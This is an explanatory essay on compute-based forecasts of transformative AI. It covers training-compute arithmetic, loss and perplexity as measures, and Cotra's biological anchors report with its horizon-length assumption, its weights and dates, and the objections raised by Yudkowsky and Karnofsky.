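# From Compute and Loss to Capability in AI Timeline Forecasts

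## How a compute-based forecast turns computation into ability

A compute-based forecast estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computation ("compute") to train an AI system with a specified level of ability. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is the best-known example, and later forecasters have kept much of its structure even where they replaced its numbers.

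The "TAI" in that title is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters have made this definition more precise in different ways. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, has in mind systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a 2023 essay from the research group Epoch AI, uses numerical tests. It dates transformative AI to the first year after 2022 in which gross world product or world primary energy use passes 130% of its previous yearly peak, or fewer than a billion humans remain alive. The energy test is there in case economic statistics miss the boom, and the population test in case AI causes a catastrophe without a boom. The two definitions can give different dates, because a system might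 be able to do the work some time before the economy shows it, and the essay expects adoption to lag by more than a year.

### Compute required and compute available

A compute-based forecast compares the demand for compute with the supply. Epoch AI breaks Cotra's framework into two questions: how much compute would it take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and how likely is it that someone can afford that much in a given year? The forecast date is the year in which supply reaches demand. Both are measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication.

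Supply is a product:

compute available = dollars spent on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × gain from better algorithms

Budgets can grow quickly for a while, but no company can spend more than some fraction of the world's output on one training run. Factories set another limit. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) estimates that roughly 15% of chip-making capacity already goes to AI chips. That share can double fewer than three times before it reaches 100%, and further growth then depends on building new factories. FLOP per dollar depends on how fast chips improve, and the last factor depends on how fast researchers find ways to get the same result from fewer operations.

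Cotra's framework assumed a model about ten times the size of a human brain, and on the hardest tasks each attempt would take days, weeks or months of thinking. According to Karnofsky, training such a model on such tasks would have cost something like a million trillion dollars in 2021. Cotra projected that AI labs might eventually be able to spend $1 trillion or more, so cheaper chips and better algorithms would have to cut the cost by a factor of a million or so.

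Demand is much less certain than supply. Cotra told the podcast AXRP (2021) that her estimate of the required compute spanned about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). An example with round, invented figures shows how this uncertainty affects a forecast date. Suppose a developer can afford 10²⁵ FLOP today, and each year budgets triple, chips deliver 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and algorithms become 2.4 times as efficient. Together these increase supply about tenfold a year, so a requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP would be met in five years and one of 10³⁶ in eleven. If budgets stop growing after the fifth year, supply grows by a factor of only about 3.4 a year. Each further order of magnitude then takes 1.9 years, and the larger requirement is met after more than sixteen years instead of eleven.

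All of this assumes that compute is what limits AI progress. Epoch AI argues that this is mostly true, because systems such as GPT-4 would have been far too expensive to train in 1980, and because a developer who spends compute efficiently needs data to grow by only about half as many orders of magnitude as compute. Karnofsky points out that a lab must also arrange the training so that the system gets an enormous number of tries at the task that matters, which may be prohibitively difficult for a task like doing original science. The Epoch essay similarly concedes that scarce data could delay the automation of particular tasks even if it does not delay AI in general.

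### Counting training compute

Forecasters rarely need an exact count of operations, because a short rule gets close. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network multiplies a number by each of its parameters (the adjustable values that training sets) and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, at about twice that cost. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, therefore counted six FLOP per parameter per token:

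C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²), which is about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Hoffmann and colleagues also checked the rule against a fuller count for six models of up to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than 10%. The rule is less accurate for DeepMind's earlier and larger Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 5.0 × 10²³, while their fuller count gives 6.3 × 10²³, about a quarter higher, or a tenth of an order of magnitude. This gap is negligible next to a requirement that is uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

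More importantly, a "training compute" figure usually covers only the final training run, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* states. It excludes experiments and abandoned runs, which are expensive. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with half the operations, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP using that method counts as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old one. Forecasters therefore specify a year when they state a compute requirement, as in FLOP "using 2020 algorithms".

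Measuring algorithmic progress requires deciding what counts as "the same result". Epoch AI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, halved about every nine months. That is a gain of 2.5 times a year, with wide uncertainty, and it probably overstates general progress because some of the techniques help only with ImageNet. For language models, the usual measure is prediction error, which may instead understate progress. Companies have shifted effort towards reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and better data, and *What's going on with AI progress and trends* notes that these might improve performance on tasks much more than they improve prediction.

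### Loss, perplexity and the entropy of text

A language model starts out in pretraining, where it does one thing over and over: given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers score it by the probability it gave to the token that did come next. Suppose the text so far is "The kettle began", and the next three words are "to whistle loudly". (Treat each word as one token.)

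| Next word | Probability from the model | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| to | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| whistle | 0.30 | 1.204 |
| loudly | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| Average | | 1.435 |

The negative log is a measure of surprise. It is zero for a word the model was certain of, and it climbs steeply as the probability falls, so "loudly" contributes more than the other two words together. The average, 1.435, is the loss. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and its unit, when the logs are natural ones, is the nat. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the same recipe. In symbols, for a text of T tokens,

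loss = −(1/T) Σ ln q(token | all earlier tokens)

where q is the model's probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.435 ≈ 4.2. On average, the model was about as unsure as someone choosing blindly among four equally likely words.

Loss can also be read as a measure of compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the negative base-2 log of a token's probability is the smallest number of bits that can store the token for a reader who has the same model. The three words above take about 6.2 bits to store. A better predictor is thus a better compressor, and *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), treats prediction and compression as equivalent.

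No model can push the loss to zero, because people do not write predictably. An identity from information theory separates the part that training can remove from the part that it cannot:

loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, the loss that a perfect predictor would still have. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from errors in the model's probabilities. Suppose that after a certain phrase people write "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half. Even a perfect predictor has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, at that spot. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2 has an average loss of 0.916 nats. The difference, 0.223 nats, is the KL divergence, which is the only part of the loss that more training can reduce.

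The identity holds exactly for the average over everything the source of the text might produce, but only approximately for a sample. Nobody knows the true probabilities behind human writing, so researchers see only the sum and have to infer its parts. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the parts by fitting a formula that adds a constant, a term that shrinks as the model grows, and a term that shrinks as the data grow. They interpret the constant, the irreducible loss, as the entropy of natural text. The rest of the loss is the reducible loss.

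A loss also means little unless we know the text it was measured on and the tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists this among the metric's obvious problems, since both vary between model families. Comparisons work best on one fixed text. For example, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed a series of 13 OpenAI models for the evaluation group METR, all scored on the same held-out portion of OpenAI's own code.

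### Why a forecast needs a bridge assumption

Forecasters are drawn to loss because it changes so regularly with compute. A scaling law is an equation that researchers fit to many training runs and then extend to larger ones. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell as a power law in compute across eight orders of magnitude, with every tenfold increase in compute lowering loss by about 11%. A forecaster can therefore predict, with some confidence, what loss a run a hundred times larger would reach. The scaling law does not predict what a system with that loss could do.

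One problem is that loss is an average over all tokens, while success at a task often depends on a few. In a 1,000-token mathematical argument, for example, one token might determine whether the proof is right. If a model doubles the probability it gives to that token, from 0.4 to 0.8, its average loss on the passage falls by about 0.0007 nats. Predicting punctuation slightly better could lower the loss by more without improving the proofs.

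Pretraining is also only the first stage. Later, reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage, though he considers the loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore differ a good deal in ability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among reasoning models with downloadable weights, scores on a broad index of benchmarks rose even when base-model perplexity was held fixed, about half as fast as the best such models improved overall.

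Loss and ability are correlated, and Raschka remarks on how well loss still tracks the performance that users perceive. But a forecast also has to match a particular amount of compute, or a particular loss, to a particular ability. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

A bridge assumption fills this gap by converting training compute or loss into a level of capability. The bridge variable is the measured quantity used for the conversion, such as loss itself or a benchmark score. Forecasters need a bridge assumption because they are estimating the requirement for a system that nobody has built yet, so they can't read it from a past training run. As Epoch AI writes, "we first need some way of mapping training compute to performance". Forecasts that don't use loss also need one, since someone who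 extends a trend in benchmark scores must still decide which score amounts to transformative AI. An error in the bridge assumption changes the forecast date. In the invented example above, an error of three orders of magnitude moves the date by three years while budgets are growing, and by nearly six once they have stopped growing.

Since 2020 forecasters have relied mainly on three sorts of bridge:

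- Training signal length: Cotra's report assumed that a task takes more compute to learn the more experience a system must go through before it gets a useful signal of how well it did, a step that technical reviewers, by Karnofsky's account, found the most contentious in the analysis.
- Indistinguishability: Epoch AI's Direct Approach of 2023 assumed that if a model's mathematics papers, say, are impossible to tell from those of human mathematicians, the model must be at least as competent as they are.
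- Direct measures of capability: later forecasts extend a trend in what models can already do, using measures such as the two in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's task time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half of the time.

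## 2020: effective horizon length in the biological anchors report

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalls working on the biological anchors report from about May 2019, three months after OpenAI released its language model GPT-2, to July 2020, a month after GPT-3. She posted a draft that September. The report describes transformative AI as a single trained model with many copies at work. To count as transformative, the AI must increase economic growth tenfold, so that the world economy would double in about two and a half years instead of 25.

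Earlier forecasters, including Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky, estimated the brain's computing power and asked when a computer that powerful would be cheap. Cotra told Filan, the host of AXRP, that this tended to put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. She thought it left out a large cost, because someone who owns a powerful enough computer still has to find the program to run on it. In machine learning, that search is training, and horizon length is used to estimate its cost.

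### The six anchors

A biological anchor is a quantity from biology used in place of the unknown training requirement. Different ways of estimating how much computation went into "training" a human brain give very different answers. Cotra used six anchors and weighted each by her probability that the smallest sufficient training run would require roughly the amount of computation that anchor implies. She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six are too low.

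| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-sized processing, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
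| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP in total. That is only ten times the compute DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. Cotra raised the median by three orders of magnitude, partly because existing models need far more experience than a person does. She then raised it by one more because companies could already have afforded the cheaper training runs, yet no transformative AI had resulted.

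For the evolution anchor, Cotra supposed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, or 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, they would have performed 10⁴¹ FLOP. The genome anchor is a compromise in which training has to set only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome, but each training sample lasts between one and 32 years. She doubted that researchers could soon design a network that does so much processing with so few parameters.

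The three neural network anchors together have 65% of the weight, and Cotra wrote that they drive her views the most. They use the same formula and differ only in horizon length.

### The formula for the neural network anchors

In Cotra's notation,

training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. KP^α is the number of training samples, each one horizon long. According to Epoch AI, a subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model processes three or four words per subjective second, however fast its hardware runs.

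**FLOP per subjective second.** Cotra based F on an estimate of the brain's computation by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP. The central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra then made two adjustments, which she described to Filan. Human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts, as cameras are worse than eyes, but a transformative model can do without some of the brain's abilities, which might reduce the computation it needs by one order of magnitude. On balance she added one order of magnitude, so F is about 10¹⁶.

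**Parameters.** Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, which is the processing of one input. Cotra thought that 0.1 to 10 forward passes a second would be enough. Synapses fire at about that rate, people speak about 2.5 words a second, and human reaction time is about a quarter of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with F = 10¹⁶ would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She expected smaller models to be more likely, since researchers would try to use less data, and chose an F about 30 times the parameter count, P. The median model has 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

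Theoretical results in machine learning suggest that the number of training samples should grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, which would make the exponent α equal to 1. For her central estimate, Cotra relied mainly on the language-model scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and took α to be about 0.8, with wide error bars. At 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as many samples. It also performs ten times as many FLOP per subjective second, so training it takes about 63 times as much compute. In a worked calculation in the report, Cotra sets the constant K to 1,700.

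She could base the other quantities on neuroscience or on existing training runs, but she considered every value of H from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

### What the horizon measures

Effective horizon length is the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes the full definition, which also lists what can make the horizon longer: rare or noisy feedback, delayed consequences, luck, and important but uncommon situations.

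A developer who makes a small change to one parameter of a language model can test whether it helped by running both versions on the same text and comparing the probabilities they gave to the actual next token at each point. A second's worth of text contains several such comparisons.

Now suppose the model has to run a project, such as opening a clinic, and nobody can judge the result for three months. To compare the two versions, the developer must let each run for about eight million subjective seconds. Even if one succeeds and the other fails, the developer learns little, because the worse version may have been lucky and the result does not show which of thousands of decisions made the difference. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, a single attempt takes about 8 × 10²² FLOP, nearly as much as all of AlphaStar's training.

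The horizon is a property of the training problem, so the same task can have a shorter horizon if the developer finds a way to give feedback sooner. Cotra's example in the conversation with Filan was making coffee. A model has to walk to the kitchen, start the pot, wait and pour, and it might receive no reward until the cup is full. The developer can shorten the horizon by rewarding each correct step instead.

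Filan asked whether effective horizon length was just another name for noise in the training signal. Cotra replied with the example of a developer training a model on ImageNet who flips a coin and tells the model only half the time whether it labelled a picture correctly. The model will need more pictures, but it can process them all at once because no guess depends on another. The steps of making coffee, by contrast, have to happen in order. This sense of horizon length is narrower than the report's, which counts noise as one of the things that lengthen a horizon. Cotra separated the two because she was content to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as present ones, whereas horizons seemed to be growing. In 2015, systems that played Atari games took account of roughly the next seven seconds. By 2020, those playing StarCraft and Dota, an online battle game, looked minutes ahead.

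The formula also assumes that training compute rises in direct proportion to the horizon length. An artificial example shows why this might be reasonable. If a designer inserts a blank screen after every frame of a video game, the model does twice the computation to learn the same amount. But a real three-month project isn't a short task padded with blank screens, and what a model learns in the first week may help it in the tenth.

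### The median model at three horizons

With the median values, the number of samples is

KP^α = 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 1,700 × 3.8 × 10¹¹ ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴

At a horizon (H) of one second, each sample takes 10¹⁶ FLOP, so training requires 10¹⁶ × 1 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ = 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Increasing H makes each sample longer but doesn't change the model or the number of samples.

| Horizon (subjective seconds) | Everyday equivalent | Training FLOP | Total subjective experience |
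|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading three or four words | 6.5 × 10³⁰ | 20 million years |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 6.5 × 10³³ | 20 billion years |
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 6.5 × 10³⁶ | 20 trillion years |

For comparison, Cotra calculated that GPT-3 had trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading, and AlphaStar on 400,000 years of StarCraft. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a price she considered optimistic for 2020, the training run with a one-second horizon would have cost $65 trillion, and each thousandfold increase in the horizon multiplies that cost by a thousand.

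These figures use a single value for each factor, but Cotra gave every factor a range, and the medians of her full distributions are somewhat lower. Dividing each of her three medians by the corresponding median horizon gives between 3 × 10²⁹ and 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP for each second of horizon.

To cover the whole range of plausible horizons she cut it, "somewhat arbitrarily" as she put it, into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale:

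- Short: 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a median of 32 seconds.
- Medium: 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds, with a median of 8.8 hours.
- Long: 1,000,000 to 1,000,000,000 seconds (32 years), with a median of one year.

Within each part the distribution is log-uniform, so that a horizon between 1 and 10 seconds is as likely as one between 10 and 100. The bottom of the scale is close to the shortest-horizon problems that researchers already solved in 2020. The top is longer than people in the human ancestral environment took to grow up and have children. (The report prints the start of the long range as 8.8 hours, but a median of one year fits only a start of a million seconds, which is also the figure in Epoch AI's summary.)

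### Why the horizon might be long

Cotra argues for long horizons on the grounds that a model that speeds up the whole economy tenfold would need to learn new things about as efficiently as a person does. It would have to take over many kinds of work, or do the hardest parts of science and engineering, and in either case it would keep encountering things that its training data did not cover. GPT-3 had read vastly more than any human, but was still much less useful than a human in nearly every job that consists of working with language.

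Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model's parameters a little after each batch of examples. Cotra noted that researchers had used it for decades without making it dramatically more data-efficient, and she thought it unlikely that anyone would design by hand a method that learned as efficiently as people do. She expected developers to resort to meta-learning, in which stochastic gradient descent produces a model that has its own, faster way of learning.

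Natural selection seems to have done something similar. Over hundreds of millions of generations, it favoured animals that learned well, but differences in learning ability affected selection only after the animals had lived long enough to reproduce or fail to, which took months or years. Cotra's naive starting assumption was that if training has to select for the same ability, distinguishing slightly better learners from slightly worse ones would take about as long.

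Unlike the evolution anchor, the long-horizon anchor uses only the length of a generation from evolution, and it assumes that gradient descent searches far more efficiently than evolution did.

She also sketched two forms such training might take. In one, several copies of a model would compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds, in episodes lasting several subjective years. In the other, the model would spend a few subjective years on a theorem or a novel, and a human judge would assess the result. The model would have to run much faster than real time, or a single sample would take years.

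In 2020, meta-learning had produced little, and no model could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. Cotra argued that her framework predicted this. Suppose learning games that quickly has a horizon of one hour and needs a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. Training then takes 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁰, samples and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have cost about $200 million, far more than anyone would pay for a model that learns video games.

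The calculation answers an objection to the theory but provides little evidence for it. Cotra says meta-learning might have disappointed because the models were too small, the horizons were too short, or both. The same example counts against the genome anchor. With one hour-long sample for each of 750 million parameters, the run would have cost less than $3 million, and various attempts at this kind of learning had failed.

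### Why it might be short

Much useful work comes in short, repetitive pieces. Cotra thought it likely that models trained at short horizons could automate more than 5% of the economically valuable work that people do, or make it much more efficient. In customer service, for example, a developer could train a model on general text, then call transcripts, then customer ratings. A call lasts a few minutes, but most of the difficulty is in producing sensible English, and the model gets feedback on that at every word. A good reply also often depends only on what the customer has just said.

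Automating customer service would not transform the world, so Cotra also listed ways developers might train harder skills without waiting for the final result.

One method is to give feedback that accounts for long-term effects. Small children care mostly about immediate approval, but adults can use approval to get them to brush their teeth, which benefits them years later. Likewise, a person who knows what good research looks like can reward a promising step right away. A model can also imitate experts, whose behaviour already reflects long experience. These methods work especially well if judging an action takes many fewer parameters than performing it, because a small amount of human feedback can then train a small model to score the large model's actions as often as necessary.

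Another approach is to break long thinking into short steps. People deciding whether to sell a company can usually explain their reasons, and the reasons behind those. A developer could train a model on single steps of reasoning, chain many of them together to reach a decision, and then train the model to produce that decision directly. DeepMind had trained the game-playing system AlphaZero in much this way.

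Skills might also carry over from short problems to long ones. A model trained to add numbers of one, two and three digits may learn the rules of arithmetic, because that is the easiest way to get all the sums right, and those rules work for numbers of any length. Sometimes the model has to act only at the start of a long task. If a decision takes a minute and its consequences take a year to unfold, simulating the year may take much less compute than running the model for a year.

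Finally, the long-range part of a task may be simple. Cotra imagined a simulated body with many joints that earns a reward only if it keeps moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move at all is hard, but the body gets immediate feedback on it. There is very little to learn about which way to go, although each attempt takes 10,000 steps. If learning to move takes 10,000 times as many samples as learning the direction, the average horizon is only about two steps. She saw a hint of this in OpenAI's Dota system, which had a horizon of about two minutes but beat human players in games lasting about 20 minutes. It was brilliant at fast combat, which was enough to win despite its mediocre strategy.

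Most real tasks mix horizons, so the effective horizon depends on how they average out. Some researchers told Cotra that predicting what comes next would account for nearly all of the training compute, because a model that predicts well has already learned most of the concepts it needs. This would keep the effective horizon near the bottom of the scale. Others thought that perhaps 1% or 10% of the training data would have to consist of very long samples. If 1% of the samples last a year, the average is more than three and a half days, however short the rest are.

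Cotra also modeled an intermediate possibility in a spreadsheet. The horizons run from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times the last. A fraction q of the samples has the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on. With q = 0.8, meaning that short-range skills transfer well, the average horizon is 15 minutes. With q = 0.2, it is 4.4 years. Nobody had measured q, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the requirement by a factor of about 150,000.

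Cotra began her investigation leaning towards the view that long samples would dominate, and ended it very uncertain. She also expected developers to get better at shortening horizons, making a horizon of a few minutes more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Her model kept the probability of short horizons fixed over time, though she noted that a more accurate model would raise it.

### Evidence and judgement in the weights

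Cotra could estimate model size and the number of samples, though with wide margins, from synapse counts, the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, and scaling laws fitted to real training runs. For the horizon length, she had analogies and a few cases. Animal generations last months or years, but we can only guess whether machine training must repeat that aspect of evolution. The Dota system did well with a short horizon, but a game may not be representative of other tasks.

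The weights depended heavily on her judgement. She started with the evolution anchor, which requires the most compute, and put the chance that this much compute or less would be enough at 90%, because existing models had already matched some animal abilities with vastly less computation than evolution used. She put the chance that the long-horizon requirement or a smaller one would be enough at 80%, because that anchor's assumptions are fairly standard or cautious throughout and include no shortcuts, but she could imagine someone else saying one in three.

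She then divided up the 80%, giving 5% to the lifetime anchor and 10% to the genome anchor. Short horizons got 20%, in part because several researchers found it plausible that learning to predict would take most of the compute. She gave the most, 30%, to medium horizons because, if the naive horizon is many months, the shortcuts could quite plausibly reduce it by two or three orders of magnitude, to hours or days, while reducing it to minutes or seconds would take five or six. Long horizons got the remaining 15%.

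Cotra told Filan that the weights were "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise". Almost all the criticism she had received was about them. Some people were convinced that the lifetime anchor would work, and others that nothing using less compute than the evolution anchor would. As a check, she had tried giving all the anchors equal weight and using only the three neural network anchors. Neither moved the median much, though equal weights considerably changed the probability of transformative AI within five or ten years.

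Cotra also lowered the probability of low compute requirements under every anchor. She reasoned that if a transformative model cost only a few million dollars to train, some company would already have trained one. She therefore ruled out requirements below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP, left the probability of those above 10²⁷ unchanged, and reduced the probability of those in between, with larger reductions for lower requirements. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. People who expected transformative AI within about five years objected that she had nearly ruled out their view in advance, and she conceded that she had, though not absolutely.

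She told Filan that horizon length had not "been directly studied at all", and gave the example of a puzzle game in which a good player needs an hour to solve a level and gets no score until the end. If a model learned the game with much less compute than an hour-long horizon implies, she would put far more weight on short horizons for everything.

### The requirement and the date

If we add up the anchors' weights in order of increasing compute, the total passes 50% within the medium-horizon anchor, so the median of the combined distribution is very roughly 10³⁴ or 10³⁵ FLOP. The median forecast therefore depends heavily on tasks whose feedback takes hours or days.

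In the interview, Cotra ranked the brain's computing power as the most important input to get right, because all the anchors use it directly or indirectly, and horizon length as the second. Spending has less room to change the forecast. Filan pointed out that budgets could hardly rise more than two orders of magnitude above Cotra's ceiling, while her horizon lengths span nine.

Epoch AI lists Cotra's main assumptions for the supply side of the forecast. The amount of compute needed for a given result halves every two to three years as algorithms improve, up to a limit that differs between anchors. The price of compute halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude. After 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Cotra gave a 10% probability to all the anchors being too low,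 and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

The model gave about an 8% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at about 15%. By 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, but credited the report with foreseeing the AI boom.

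She thought the model was probably too optimistic about the near term, when regulation or another unforeseen obstacle could cause delays, and too pessimistic about later decades, by which time researchers would probably have found routes to transformative AI other than scaling up 2020 methods.

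## 2020 to 2023: objections to horizon length and the first experiment

In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the best-known attack on Cotra's report, a long essay against biology-based forecasts that is mostly an imaginary dialogue with forecasters from 1988 onwards. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra's median of 2052. He offered few numbers, though he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously.

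### Biology and unknown algorithms

Yudkowsky starts with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. Moravec projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010, and expected strong AI at about the same time. The hardware arrived in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Moravec could plot only how much computing power exists, and Yudkowsky argues that the date also depends on how much people know about building minds and how much computing power a mind requires at that level of knowledge.

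Cotra had estimated the compute needed to train a brain-sized network instead of the compute needed to run a brain, but Yudkowsky thought this only replaced one biological number with another. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody uses that figure to predict when AI will arrive. He expected developers to find a method that needs less compute than trillions of rounds of gradient descent on a brain-sized network. He argued that because knowledge accumulates, an estimate of the required compute that assumes today's methods will predictably be too high.

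The model accounts for better algorithms by halving the compute requirement every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that, at this rate, methods would have become only about 50 times as efficient since 2006. This would mean that any AI result of 2021 could be reproduced with 2006 techniques and 50 times the compute, which he found absurd.

His objection is more damaging to horizon length than to the other terms in Cotra's formula. While a synapse count at least describes a real brain, the horizon describes how one training method gets feedback, and a different method might have no such quantity.

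In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky concedes much of this. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI by blind trial and error on long-horizon tasks. He expects useful narrow systems to attract money and data and grow broader, until some combination of them automates enough research to be transformative, with no single master training run.

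Karnofsky uses the calculation to set a limit. On Cotra's projections, by 2060 a developer could afford to train a model ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take an enormous amount of computation to attempt even once. People would also have had 40 years to look for a better approach. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He normally uses that phrase to mean a probability of 60–65%, but he lowers the figure to 50% because he thinks such a claim carries a burden of proof. He puts the probability for 2036 at 10% or more. He adds that if long-horizon tasks turn out to matter, it is hard to see how there could be enough compute by that date.

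Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. He argued that a compute-heavy method sets an upper limit only if it works, and he suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to human size would level off not far above GPT-3. Karnofsky answered that something fairly close to that design would probably be enough with decades of further work. Models of the same general design have since gone well past the level Yudkowsky had in mind, although developers also added reinforcement learning, which his guess about plain scaling did not cover. Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would arrive before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because people would find something else. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that no new paradigm had appeared, but that he was right about the direction of the error.

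Interpreting the model's dates as upper bounds is also hard to reconcile with how Cotra and Karnofsky used them. An upper bound should be later than one's best guess, yet Cotra treated the model's median as a rough central estimate, and Karnofsky's own median of 2060 was later still. Both were weighing the upper bound against obstacles outside the model. Cotra told Filan that a collection of specialised models might have a transformative effect sooner, while a shortage of data and training environments might delay it. Overestimating the horizon leaves an upper bound valid but makes a median too late.

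### Paying for only part of the horizon

Other critics accepted the framework but questioned whether training would require all the compute that a long horizon implied. Some of the researchers Cotra consulted had argued that a model pretrained on text might then need to train on only a small number of long tasks.

Suppose the long task takes a million subjective seconds, or about 12 days, and makes up a fraction f of the training samples, while the rest last one second. Training then takes roughly 1 + 1,000,000f times as much compute as it would with short samples alone. When f is one in a million, the long samples use as much compute as all the short ones. For Cotra's median model, with 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples, that fraction still allows 650 million attempts at a 12-day task. If a well-pretrained model needs only a few thousand attempts, the long horizon adds almost nothing to the compute required.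 The dispute is therefore about how many long attempts a model still needs after pretraining, which nobody knew in 2020.

One argument for a long horizon length appeals to evolution. If skill at short problems were enough to produce long-range planning, bees and mice could seemingly have evolved into planners easily, but they did not. The analogy is weak for language models because they learn from human writing, which already records the results of a great deal of long-range planning, and bees have nothing comparable to learn from.

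Both sides expected impressive results on short tasks, so such results could not settle the disagreement either. Seeing a model improve on long tasks after very little training on them would help settle it.

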